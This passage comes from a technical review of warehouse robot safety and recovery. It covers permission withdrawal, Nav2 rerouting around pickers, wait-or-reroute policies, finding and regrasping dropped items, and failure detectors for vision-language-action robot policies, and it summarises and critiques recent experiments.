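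Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. If a supervisor cancels a safe job, the robot has time to finish pushing the tote in. If a picker puts her hand on the shelf, a protective stop interrupts the push, so the team needs to plan for that too. Some plants already handle some of these cases with the operating states of their packaging machines or with valves that move to a set position when power fails, but he advises checking that these cover every case.

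He suggests testing the plan by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behavior with the approved exit. Random timing can expose dangerous moments that nobody thought to list, but it takes many trials. If the tote is unsupported for half a second in a 20-second cycle, each trial has a 2.5% chance of catching that moment, so the team needs about 120 trials for a 95% chance of catching it. It makes sense to test the known transitions deliberately first, then use random trials to look for others.

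Gill-Lakhowal also wants teams to document who approved each exit, what permission the robot had throughout the action, and how quickly a withdrawal of that permission reaches the motors. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels another 30 cm during a 0.3-second delay, and by then it may be in the next stage, which has a different exit.

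## Experiments on rerouting around people

If a picker stays in the way after a vehicle has stopped safely for her, the task layer has to choose whether the vehicle waits, squeezes past or takes another aisle to deliver its tote. The safety layer prevents most wrong choices from injuring anyone, but those choices can still waste time, get in workers' way or hold up other robots.

### How a vehicle replans

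A typical AMR plans its route on a cost map, a grid in which each cell has a penalty for driving through it. Cells with obstacles are forbidden, and cells near them have high penalties. A global planner finds the route to the goal with the lowest total penalty, and a local controller turns the next stretch of it into wheel speeds.

Nav2 is an open-source navigation system with well-documented defaults. According to Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*, it plans a new route once a second. If the planner fails, Nav2 clears the global cost map and tries again. If the controller can't follow the route, Nav2 clears the local cost map, which covers the robot's surroundings. Clearing helps when a picker has walked away but the map still shows an obstacle where she stood. If the robot remains stuck, Nav2 works through four recovery behaviours:

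| Order | Action | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear both cost maps | – |
| 2 | Turn on the spot | 90 degrees |
| 3 | Wait | 5 seconds |
| 4 | Back up | 30 cm at 0.15 m/s |

After each successful action, Nav2 tries to navigate again, which may produce a different route. If that fails, it moves on to the next action. After six retries, it reports failure to the program that set the goal, which might then call a person. Nav2's *Navigate To Pose* explains that the retries give temporary problems, such as crowding, time to pass. But six retries include only one 5-second wait, because the last two go back to clearing the maps and turning. If a picker needs a few minutes to fill an order, the robot could run out of retries before the picker moves.

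Some of these actions are risky near people. Clearing the maps also deletes real obstacles until the sensors detect them again. Turning can swing a long load into someone, and backing up moves the robot towards anyone behind it, so the safety layer has to cover those directions too.

The robot may also reroute before it waits. If another aisle is open, the planner can find it within a second and send the robot there, even if the picker was about to move. When two routes are similar in length, the robot may keep switching between them. *[Nav2] Feedback Required*, a forum post by the developers, describes a fix that replans only every 15 seconds unless something blocks the current path. A variant in Nav2's *Navigate To Pose With Consistent Replanning And If Path Becomes Invalid* replans every 10 seconds. According to Nav2's *PathLongerOnApproach*, developers can also make the robot pause near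 its goal before it accepts a much longer route, by default one at least twice as long.

### The freezing robot problem

In a sufficiently complex crowd, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so replanning doesn't help. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

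Uncertainty about where people will walk is one reason a robot can fail to find a way around them. Suppose two people 3 m apart walk towards a vehicle, and its software can predict their sideways speed only to within 0.3 m/s. Four seconds ahead, each could be up to 1.2 m to either side of the predicted position. Only 0.6 m of the gap is certain to stay free, so a vehicle 0.8 m wide has no safe route between them, even if both people keep walking straight.

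Better predictions help in a sparse crowd, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. If two people walk side by side down a narrow aisle, their paths leave no gap for the robot. They would probably move into single file for someone coming the other way, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for this.

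The proposed solution is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, start with a probability for each path on its own. For every pair and every moment, they then multiply by a factor

$$1-\alpha e^{-d/(2h^2)}$$

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 where two paths meet and close to 1 where they are far apart. Collisions therefore become very improbable, and in the most probable combination everyone gives way a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination and then recalculates.

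One experiment took place among lunchtime customers in a university cafeteria. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor while overhead cameras tracked the people around it. An operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Any run stopped this way counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts people's destinations but not cooperation | 126 | 63% |
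| Predicts cooperation but not destinations | 89 | 28% |
| Predicts both | 108 | 19% |

Modelling cooperation clearly helped, but the threefold difference in unsafe runs, from 63% to 19%, overstates the benefit because the planners faced different mixes of crowds. Nearly half of the runs without a cooperation model fell in the four densest bands of crowding, compared with a fifth of the runs with the planner that predicted both. Based on the best planner's results in each band, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the worst. That is still half the rate of the planner without cooperation, though the estimate is less certain because the densest bands contain few runs.

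A simple reactive planner, which slowed or stopped to avoid collisions, was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward until the crowd thinned.

Warehouses are rarely that crowded. Two pickers in an aisle 3 m wide and 20 m long make a density of about 0.03 people per square metre, but if they stand side by side, they can block it as effectively as a crowd.

### When people don't make room

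A robot whose route depends on people making room can drive towards a gap that never opens. The safety layer stops it, but by then it is close to the people and probably in their way.

In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 80 people, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse. Two people at a time built towers of blocks at small tables around a square 3.5 m across, while a robot drove between the tables at up to 0.3 m/s. The density was 0.16 people per square metre. A motion-capture system gave the robot everyone's position, so poor person detection can't explain the results.

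The researchers measured how much each party's movements helped to avoid a predicted collision. A score of zero means no contribution, and a negative score means moving towards the collision. The robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04 in Michigan, compared with 0.18 and 0.02 in Toulouse. People left most of the avoiding to the robot. In Michigan, they often ignored the 24.5 kg robot and reached around it for their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck near the tables. The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kg, which may be why people yielded to it more often, but the two groups also differed in age and country.

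Neither of the two prediction models that account for interaction made the people and robot more productive as a team than when the robot ignored people. One of the models updated only 8 times a second, compared with 50 for the simplest methods, though pilot tests suggested that this was fast enough. Participants could easily walk around the slow robot, so the result doesn't justify ignoring people. They also found the robot that ignored them more uncomfortable than the one with the better of the two models. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster. The comparison of methods didn't measure collisions, so it can't establish which method is safest.

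These findings don't necessarily contradict the cafeteria results. Trautman and colleagues had found that customers barely noticed an earlier, slimmer robot, so they gave it a torso-like shape, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. The customers also weren't building block towers. A picker concentrating on an order is probably more like the tower builders.

In some experiments, researchers tell participants to cooperate with the robot. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), researchers told ten men to react to a robot as they would to a bicycle on a sidewalk, then had them meet it head-on in a corridor 3.2 m wide. Such a test can show how smoothly a person and a robot pass when both give way, but not whether a busy worker would give way.

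A robot can also avoid collisions and still make people feel unsafe. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) reports no collisions and at least 0.7 m of clearance from static and moving obstacles in tests with up to three robots, but factory workers may want more room than that.

Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, tested ten employees of a forklift manufacturer as a large driverless order-picking truck drove around them. The truck slowed from 1.6 to 0.8 m/s as it approached, and the workers squeezed a trigger whenever they felt threatened. They squeezed it in 75% of the closest passes, half of the medium ones and 20% of the widest. They preferred a passing distance of 1.5 to 2 m. The study measures distances to the centre of the truck, so the free gap is smaller, but many aisles would still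 be too narrow for the truck to pass at the preferred distance.

The same workers encountered the truck in virtual reality and felt slightly less safe there. Virtual tests may therefore overstate how much room people want, though ten participants are too few to set a distance. The real and virtual trucks followed pre-programmed paths around a person standing still, and someone walking might want a different distance.

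### Announcing the robot's route

People might make room more readily if they knew where the robot was going next. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), 210 online participants each watched ten short videos of a four-legged robot signalling its next move with lights, text, sound or expressive movement. Some signals contradicted each other. Participants predicted what the robot would do and rated their confidence and trust. The study tested whether people understood the signals, but nobody had to step out of a robot's way.

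*Visual Proactivity* (2026) had 30 people meet a real robot that showed them its intended route. In one example, a person changed course without the robot having to ask. But the study's hypotheses concern whether people understand the robot and prefer it to one that only reacts, so this kind of evidence can't establish that a displayed route reduces delays or near misses.

Howey and colleagues' truck flashed an amber light before every swerve, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of the light. They cite earlier user tests in which people relied mainly on a vehicle's current movement and may not have considered lights or sounds. If that is typical, a robot should move aside early enough for its movement to act as the signal.

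It is hard to judge how early a robot should move aside for a person. In a pilot study for a delivery robot in residential buildings, *Look Further* (2026) tested several ways for the robot to pass a person in a corridor, with ten participants. They preferred a robot that started in the middle and then moved to one side. When it began moving aside 6 m away, they found it uncomfortably close, but at 10 m some found the movement confusing. The researchers chose 8 m. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot drives at 1 m/s, they meet about three seconds later. At a blind corner, the robot doesn't have 8 m to show which side it will take.

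The movement also has to convey the right information. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that signal their destination with robots that signal the side on which they will pass. In a hallway with two ends, the destination is usually obvious, but the other person needs to know the passing side.

### Arms that move aside

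*AI Robots that Avoid People*, by the Japanese robot maker FANUC, describes a fixed arm that uses cameras to detect people. If someone's hand enters its path, the arm goes around the hand without interrupting the task. It returns to its original route once the cameras show that the path is clear.

FANUC gives no test results. Moving aside also has drawbacks, such as the missed waypoints in Parma and colleagues' simulation. An arm that avoids one person's hand could move towards another person. Returning to the original path is risky too, because the arm moves back towards where the hand has just been. If the workpiece hides the hand from the cameras, the path may look clear when it isn't. A slow return would give the person more time to react.

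### Waiting or taking another route

Vehicles in narrow aisles often have no room to go around an obstacle, so they must wait or turn back. In *OSCAR*, Sahak, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose that the robot learn how long different obstacles usually stay. For each type, such as people or chairs, it estimates the probability S(t) that the obstacle is still there after t seconds. If the robot leaves first, it records only that the obstacle stayed longer than the wait. Treating that wait as the full duration would make the robot underestimate how long obstacles stay.

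The robot then chooses a maximum wait W that minimises the expected time to its goal:

$$J(W)=\int_0^W A_{\text{clear}}(t)\,dF(t)+S(W)\,A_{\text{avoid}}(W)$$

Here F(t) = 1 − S(t) is the probability that the obstacle has left by time t. A<sub>clear</sub>(t) is the total remaining time if the obstacle leaves after t seconds, and A<sub>avoid</sub>(W) is the total if the robot stops waiting after W seconds and takes another route. Both totals include the time spent waiting.

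Suppose a detour adds 40 seconds. Four in five people move within 10 seconds, at evenly spread times, and the rest stay for five minutes. The expected delays are:

| Policy | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| Reroute immediately | 40 s |
| Wait up to 5 s, then reroute | 28 s |
| Wait up to 10 s, then reroute | 14 s |
| Wait until the person leaves | 64 s |

The best policy is for the robot to wait long enough for most passers-by to leave before it reroutes. Waiting longer gains little, because anyone still there will probably stay.

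Sahak and colleagues simulated robots on a network of routes where obstacles blocked about 5% of the connections. Trips averaged 265 seconds when the robot always rerouted, 218 when it always waited, and 211 when it followed a fixed rule of waiting for people but rerouting around everything else. Always rerouting was slowest partly because the robot changed route 24 times per trip and kept running into blockages. Learned waiting times reduced the average to 186 seconds, even without a memory of earlier blockages. With that memory and fewer than 20 observations of each type of obstacle, the method came within 1% of a planner that knew the true probabilities.

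The simulated people appeared and left regardless of what the robot did. A real picker might step aside when she notices a waiting robot, or stay longer because she assumes it will go around her. The team also ran 50 trips on a real robot in a university atrium, with people, chairs, bins and tubes in its way. The robot adjusted its waiting times from experience, but these trips did not test it in a warehouse. The method also minimises only the robot's travel time.

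A detour can take up workers' time and attention. It may send the robot around more blind corners, or into an aisle where nobody expects it. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) reports that forklift drivers sharing a site with AMRs found them hard to spot and occasionally unpredictable, which increased the drivers' mental workload. The paper suggests clear traffic rules. A rule such as "wait ten seconds, then use the marked detour" may be slightly slower than a waiting time the robot has learned, but workers can learn the rule and anticipate the detour.

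A robot shouldn't wait in front of an emergency exit, however short the expected delay. Sites should therefore mark places where robots may not wait, and the planner should check for them before the robot enters an aisle it might not be able to leave. If a person blocks the way ahead, the robot can then wait at the last permitted place.

### When one robot blocks the rest

In a fleet, one stopped robot can cause a queue. Suppose a vehicle stops for four minutes in a one-way aisle, and another arrives every 30 seconds. When it moves off, eight vehicles are waiting behind it. At 1.5 m each, they form a 12 m queue, which may reach into a cross-aisle and block vehicles not bound for the first aisle. If the queued vehicles leave at five-second intervals, their total delay is about 17 minutes, including that of a ninth vehicle that joins before the queue clears.

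Fleet software can send the others elsewhere as soon as the first robot reports that it has stopped. But if it sends all eight down the next aisle, they may cause another jam there, and a picker who normally sees one vehicle every few minutes has to deal with eight at once. Spreading them over several routes, or holding some back before they enter the aisle, would avoid this, though some robots would have to travel farther or wait longer.

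*CARVS* (2026), a study of how to coordinate such fleets, simulates 10 to 100 robots working with human pickers, using warehouse layouts and task records from an industrial partner. No real people took part. With either 50 or 100 robots, completed tasks rose almost in proportion to the number of workers up to about 50 workers, after which each extra worker added less. The simulation represents people partly through settings for how efficiently they work, so it can help a site plan its staffing and traffic but can't predict whether a worker will step aside for the robot at the head of a queue.

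## Experiments on finding and regrasping lost objects

A robot arm that has dropped an item can't recover it by waiting, whereas a vehicle that stops for a picker still has its tote and can drive on once the picker leaves. The arm's task software has to detect the loss, find the item and have the arm pick it up again, usually with the same cameras and gripper as before.

### How an object goes missing

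There are four reasons a robot may not find an object where it expects it. The gripper may have failed to grasp it, it may have slipped out on the way, someone may have moved it, or it may be in the right place but hidden behind something. Confusing these can make matters worse. If an item is still in the gripper but hidden from view, and the software treats it as dropped, the robot may open the gripper to try again and drop it.

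| Event | Signals that reveal it | How they mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Failed grasp | Weak vacuum, fingers that close fully, no added weight | A cup can seal against the wall of a tote, and the fingers can close on the wrong item |
| Slip in transit | A sudden change in vacuum, finger width or load | An item can slide while the vacuum holds, and acceleration changes the measured load |
| Object moved by someone | A camera image without the object, or a tug at the wrist if the gripper held it | The gripper's sensors register nothing if the robot wasn't holding the object |
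| Object hidden from view | A camera image without the object, while grip and load stay the same | If the object isn't in the gripper, the image looks the same as if someone had taken it |

*Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020), a report from a robot competition, describes simple checks for a failed grasp. With a suction tool, the software accepted a pick if the pressure in the tube fell below −55 kPa, because air stops flowing in once an item covers the cup. With a two-finger gripper, the robot lifted its hand out of the bin and tried to close the fingers again. If they didn't close fully, they were holding something. This didn't work on a second, more delicate gripper, because its 3D-printed parts were too flexible for a precise measurement. The team instead held that gripper in front of a red table tennis racket and checked the colour with a camera. These checks can show that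 the gripper holds something, but not that it is the right item.

When a robot checks its grasp also matters. Of 26 failed grasps in *GraRe* (2026), a study of how to choose between possible grasps, 15 never clearly lifted the object and 10 lifted it and then lost it. A single check just after the fingers closed might well have missed those 10 failures.

A suction gripper can lose an item because the seal breaks or because the item slides sideways. *Grasp Failure Constraints for Fast and Reliable Pick-and-Place Using Multi-Suction-Cup Grippers* (2024) models the two separately. A cup resists sliding with a force of

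$$\mu\,(f_{suc}-f_z)$$

where μ is the friction coefficient, f<sub>suc</sub> is the suction force and f<sub>z</sub> is the force pulling the item away from the cup. With a suction force of 150 newtons, a pull of 20 and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the cup can resist 65 newtons sideways. If a fast swing raises the pull to 60 newtons, that falls to 45. A pressure gauge may register nothing until the sliding item breaks the seal. Calculated strengths can also be wrong. In one test a seal failed at 122 newtons, about a fifth below the expected 155.

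Combining sensors gives earlier warning of a slip. Krueger, Rosette and Davidson (2026), in *An analysis of sensor selection for fruit picking with suction-based grippers*, recorded 83 attempts to pick apples in a commercial orchard, 11 of which failed. The gripper measured vacuum, the bending of its soft cup, the force at the wrist and the distance to the fruit. Force was the best sign that an apple had come off the tree, but it was poor at revealing an imminent slip without vacuum and bending. Of the two classifiers tested, the better one at predicting slips recognised 94.7% of the moments in the last second before a slip, but about a quarter of its warnings were false. The test set was a tenth of the picks, so it probably contained only one or two failures. Apples also hang from stems, unlike items in a tote, so the choice of sensors is more likely to apply in a warehouse than the percentages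 are.

Robots can cause items they never held to fall. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that has put more than 500,000 items on fabric shelves in a working warehouse. Items end up on the floor mainly because the new item catches on the elastic bands across the shelf, or disturbs its neighbours and something falls out. The gripper's sensors can't detect a neighbour's fall. But the system takes new images of the shelf after each placement to update its estimate of the free space, and such images could also reveal a missing item.

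### From the loss to a new grasp

After a suspected loss, the arm should stop and leave its fingers as they are, because the item may still be hanging from one cup. Stopping also makes the weight measurement at the wrist more accurate. A 1 kg item registers as about 1.3 kg when the arm accelerates upwards at 3 m/s², and about 0.7 kg when it accelerates downwards at the same rate. A low reading therefore confirms a loss only when the arm is at rest and the fingers are closed.

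Where to look for a lost item depends partly on how fast it was moving when the robot lost its grip. An item released horizontally at 2 m/s from a height of 1 m lands about 0.9 m from the point below its release, before it bounces or rolls. *GOMP-ST* (2022), a study of fast transport with suction grippers, used heavy steel blocks partly because the grip failed at lower accelerations, which kept lost blocks from flying out of the workspace.

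The software then needs a list of places where the item might be, with a probability for each. Suppose the arm was moving an item from a source bin to a tote, and the software puts the probability at 0.5 that it is in the tote, 0.3 that it is on the floor and 0.2 that it never left the bin. A look into the tote would find it 90% of the time if it were there. The look finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is in the tote after all becomes

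$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.3+0.2}=\frac{0.05}{0.55}\approx0.09$$

The other two probabilities also rise by a factor of 1/0.55, so the robot checks the floor next. If the item is there, the robot has an 80% chance of finding it. The last column shows the probabilities if it finds nothing there either.

| Place | At the start | After the tote | After the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tote | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
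| Floor | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Source bin | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

This order assumes that every look takes equally long. If the vehicle had to turn for 15 seconds to view the floor, but could check the bin in 5 seconds and a look there would find the item 90% of the time, the bin would offer the better chance per second and should come first. The calculation also treats each look as independent. If another item covers the lost one, a second look into the tote from the same angle will miss it again, so the camera has to move. The list should also include "somewhere else". Otherwise the probabilities for the three places will always add up to one, even if a picker has already put the item in her trolley.

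A robot can also search in the wrong place because its memory is out of date. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid sandwich ingredients under coloured lids and asked a robot to fetch one. With the location in memory, the software chose all 12 steps correctly. When the researchers swapped the ingredients afterwards, it chose 9 of 12 correctly. In simulated scenes with relocated objects, it corrected its memory in about 87% of cases.

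*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to choose the next view. In simulation, the robot tries 21 positions of its head camera, up to 8 cm to either side and turned by up to 24 degrees. The software counts the object's pixels in each image, discards the poor views and keeps the one with the object nearest the centre. This suits an item behind a nearby obstacle but doesn't compare separate places such as a tote and the floor. Moving the camera also takes time on the real robot, less than a second to turn it and about five seconds to raise it by 10 cm.

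After the camera finds an object, the software has to confirm that it is the right item and measure how it is lying. The improved version of CarryOn can compare each candidate with a reference image. A source bin often holds several copies of the same product, so the robot could complete the order with another copy, but it should still report the one left on the floor.

A robot can choose the right object and still grasp it badly. In *Labference* (2026), a test of robots for laboratory work, one model chose the correct calibration weight in all ten trials but completed the task in eight. In the two failed trials, the weight slipped or fell, and the robot tried to grasp it again.

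A new attempt should differ from the last one. In one GraRe sequence, the grasp that finally worked had turned by about 81 degrees. Often the fingers only need to go lower. *ARC* (2026), a method for adding reasoning to robot models, tells the model to assume, after a failed grasp, that the fingers closed too high, and CarryOn's revised skill reaches 2 cm deeper than the original. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026) trained a many-fingered hand that tries again from wherever a failed grasp leaves the object. On new objects, 14.1% and 19.4% of the successes of its two policies came after the first attempt, compared with at most 0.8% for the other methods that used an arm. Those figures apparently come from simulation. In the real-world trials, a motion-capture system supplied the object's position, so the hand didn't have to find it.

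If the attempts fail, the robot should give up within a fixed limit and call someone. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) allows each automatic recovery 50 seconds before a person takes over. The robot should also report what it dropped and where. ARC's instructions to the model forbid this: "Never narrate or explain past failures, slips, drops, or earlier attempts". That may keep the model focused on its next movement, but a site that used the model's output as the incident log would have no record of the drop, so a separate program should write the log.

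### How well robots recover

Most recent experiments use vision-language-action models (VLAs), learned policies that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They learn mainly from successful demonstrations, which rarely include dropped objects. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 situations that arose when such models failed in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. One model succeeded in 98% of ordinary trials with various objects, but in 33% after a failure. When repeating the grasp could solve the problem, the best success rates were between 39 and 57%, depending on the set of tasks. When the robot first had to clear an obstruction it had caused, no model exceeded 13%. Repeated attempts often made the situation worse, which is another reason to limit them. Models recovered better when they made fewer movements before using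 a new camera image.

ForkCast leaves the VLA unchanged and compares three options at regular intervals: carry on, move the camera and query the VLA again, or send the arm to regrasp the object. A second model predicts how the scene would look after each option and scores the progress. The robot takes the option with the highest score, so it doesn't need a separate failure alarm.

The main test covered five simulated tasks, such as placing a cup or stacking two blocks. Each method had 30 trials without a disturbance, 30 in which the object jumped 4 cm across the table, and 30 in which a thin pillar hid it.

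| Method | Undisturbed | Object displaced | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Always move the camera | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Always regrasp | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| ForkCast | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% |

Across both disturbances, ForkCast raised success from 8 of 60 trials (13.3%) to 18 (30.0%). The 95% confidence intervals overlap (7 to 24% and 20 to 43%), so the size of the gain is very uncertain. ForkCast succeeded in only five more trials than always regrasping. Wen and colleagues call the displacement a slip, but the object moves on the table early in the trial, which is more like someone nudging it than the gripper dropping it. A version that tried every option in the simulator and kept the best reached 31.7%, so choosing better among these three options would add little. Further gains would have to come mostly from better repairs.

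Wen and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot on two tasks, moving a sponge and inserting a can, each with a clear and a restricted view. ForkCast did better than the VLA in all four settings, with 30 trials per method in each. Each prediction takes about 1.4 seconds, not counting the time to move the camera, so the method is too slow to catch a falling object or react to a hand.

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, use a much simpler repair. A small add-on uses the VLA's internal signals to estimate the chance that the attempt will fail. If that chance exceeds a threshold, the arm retraces its recent movements and the unchanged VLA tries again. They tested this only in simulation. On LIBERO's ten longest tasks, with 2,500 trials per policy and condition, success changed as follows:

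| Policy | Without backtracking | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% |

Both conditions had the same time limit, so the gains don't come from extra time. On shorter tasks the effect was small and sometimes slightly negative. Landeg and Tambe explain why with a simple formula. If F is the share of attempts that would fail and S the share that would succeed, recovering a fraction c of the failures while spoiling a fraction b of the successes changes the success rate by

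$$cF-bS$$

On one set of short tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time. If false alarms spoiled just 1% of those successes, the loss would outweigh the gain from recovering every failure. Likewise, automatic backtracking is worthwhile for a warehouse arm that rarely drops anything only if false alarms are very rare.

Backtracking returns the arm to roughly where it was, but objects stay where they fell. If the arm retraces its path past the point where it grasped something, it opens the gripper again. Someone may also have stepped into the path since the robot left it.

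Recova learns repairs for particular failures. A code-writing language model rebuilds the workstation in simulation from camera recordings, attempts the task there and develops a repair whenever an attempt fails. On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the camera feeds. When it detects a problem that the robot has learned to repair, a recovery policy takes over. The robot resumes the original task only after the vision-language model has checked that the scene is ready for another attempt.

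In simulation, Recova succeeded in 78.8% of trials on one benchmark and 64.9% on another, compared with 71.7% and 38.0% for the best earlier methods. Liu and colleagues took those earlier figures from publications rather than rerunning the methods. The real-robot results are more informative. Two-armed robots packed a pencil box, stacked rings, and drew and discarded mahjong tiles, with 20 trials of each task per configuration. The original policy succeeded in 23.8% of trials on average. Success rose to 77.5% after further training on experience from the real robots, and to 87.5% with recovery skills switched on. Most of the improvement therefore came from further training on the task itself, while the recovery skills added 10 points, or eight trials in 80.

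On the tile-drawing task alone, a human took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven attempts without a takeover are still compatible with a true takeover rate of up to 35%. The monitor also reacts slowly. It checks for problems every 10 seconds and typically takes another 4.5 seconds to answer, while the arm keeps working.

The real-robot test in CarryOn is the closest to the case of the item lost in the aisle. An operator took the object from the raised gripper and put it down somewhere else. The VLA alone completed 3 of 20 trials. With a basic recovery skill that looked for the object, grasped it and checked the finger width twice, the robot completed 9. With a revised skill that reached 2 cm lower and allowed up to three attempts, looking for the object again each time, it completed 18. Wang and colleagues changed the grasp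 height and the number of attempts together, so the test doesn't show how much each change helped.

Their headline figure, a rise in success from 13% to 80%, comes from simulation and is less convincing. The 80% includes trials that succeeded only after one or two retries with a revised skill, while the 13% is for a VLA that got one attempt. The basic skill succeeded on the first attempt in 29% of trials.

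### Reaching for an item near people

In all these experiments, a recovery counts as a success if the robot completes the task. On a shared floor, it also matters where the arm goes and whether anyone else is reaching for the item. A picker who sees the item fall may well bend down for it just as the arm does. A scanner near the floor measures the distance to her feet, but her head and hands may be half a metre closer to the arm. The separation calculation has to allow for that difference, or a controller that enforces a gap of 1.19 m could leave only about 0.7 m between the arm and her head or hands.

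A robot that searches the most likely place first may start by moving its arm to the floor. Looking there is much safer than reaching there, so the software can treat them as separate decisions. The robot might search the floor by camera but regrasp on its own only inside the tote or the source bin.

Leaving a dropped item where it fell isn't safe either, because people can trip over it. If the robot drives off with a replacement, the next worker in the aisle won't know the dropped item is there. The robot should report the item's position at once, keep other vehicles away from it, and warn people nearby if it can do so without blocking the aisle.

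CarryOn includes a collision filter that checks the VLA's planned movements against nearby obstacles. In 900 simulated trials, the filter reduced the share with a safety violation from 52.6% to 6.1%. It mostly prevented contact, while the share of trials completed without a violation barely changed, at about 25%. Because the system suspends the VLA during a recovery, the 6.1% doesn't estimate how safely the arm picks up a dropped object.

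None of these studies measured how safe a recovery is for people nearby. Some involved people as part of the experiment. CarryOn had an operator take objects out of the gripper, and Recova had one supervise up to four stations and take control when the robots needed help. Nobody recorded how close a person came to the arm during a recovery, or what happened when both reached for the same object. Until someone measures this, a site has good reason to have a worker pick up dropped items while the arm is in a monitored standstill.

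## Experiments on recognising unfamiliar situations

An arm's gripper sensors usually detect a dropped item, but loose film in an aisle triggers no such signal. The cameras keep delivering images and the task software keeps turning them into movements, even if the measured distances are wrong. Researchers therefore build failure detectors, which raise an alarm when a run appears to be going wrong. Many recent detectors monitor arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs).

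### Unfamiliar, uncertain or failing

Unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) input, an uncertain policy and a failing task can each occur without the others. A policy is uncertain if it can produce very different movements from the same images. A task is failing if the robot is on course to miss its goal. Detectors often measure unfamiliarity or uncertainty because they can't measure failure directly.

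Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a tote with a strip of torn pallet wrap hanging beside it, and the training images contained nothing like the wrap. The wrap isn't in the way, so the policy may still produce the same good grasp every time. An alarm would then only waste time, even though the input is unfamiliar.

At another site, pallets with torn film arrive every day, and the training data include many examples of them. If a strip of film hangs in front of the tote, the policy may reach around it on the left one time and on the right the next. The policy is uncertain about which route to take, even though the images are familiar and both routes work.

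The task can also fail when the film is familiar and the policy produces the same movement every time. The gripper might close on the film along with the rim of the tote, so the film holds the tote back and the grip slips. A detector that measured only unfamiliarity or uncertainty would miss this failure.

### Five ways to detect trouble

**Distance from training data.** As a VLA turns images into a movement, it computes internal features, which are long lists of numbers. A distance detector stores the features from successful runs and measures how far the current ones are from them. In one version, a small network is trained to copy the output of a second, fixed network on familiar data, and its copying error rises on unfamiliar data. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 system, is a detector of this kind and needs no examples of failure. But these detectors can mistake a new task for a fault. In *Hide-and-Seek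 in Trajectories* (2026), Park, Li and colleagues tested a simple distance measure on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing would score 0.5. The measure scored 0.67 on familiar tasks and 0.51 on new ones.

**Disagreement among sampled actions.** Some policies can produce several possible movements from the same images, and a detector can measure how much they differ. Sentinel, a 2024 system, compares a policy's current plan with the one it made a moment earlier for the same period. Large changes suggest erratic behaviour. This comparison can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to assess the robot's progress.

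**Classifiers on internal features.** A small network can learn from successful and failed runs which of the policy's internal features tend to precede a failure, as in SAFE (2025). The policy already computes these features, so the classifier adds very little computation, but it may miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training runs.

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so an engineer can ask whether the tote is on the shelf. They can also give a reason, which helps the person who has to fix the problem. But they are slow and may miss a small gap between a finger and a plate.

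A world model predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out a proposed movement. The detector then scores the predicted scene, so it can raise an alarm before the arm moves. The detector may miss anything the movement doesn't cause, such as a picker tugging at the film.

The times below are for one check and exclude the time the policy takes to run. They were measured on different graphics processors, so only large differences are meaningful.

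| Family | Input | Output | Time per check | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Internal or image features | Unfamiliarity score | 10–16 ms | Failures that look familiar |
| Disagreement among actions | Several sampled movements | Spread or inconsistency | About 160 ms | Consistent mistakes |
| Classifier | Internal features | Failure score | About 1 ms or less | New kinds of failure |
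| Vision-language model | Images and a question | Verdict, sometimes a reason | 0.7–4.3 s | Small visual differences |
| World model | Image and proposed movement | Predicted risk | 14–184 ms | Events the robot doesn't cause |

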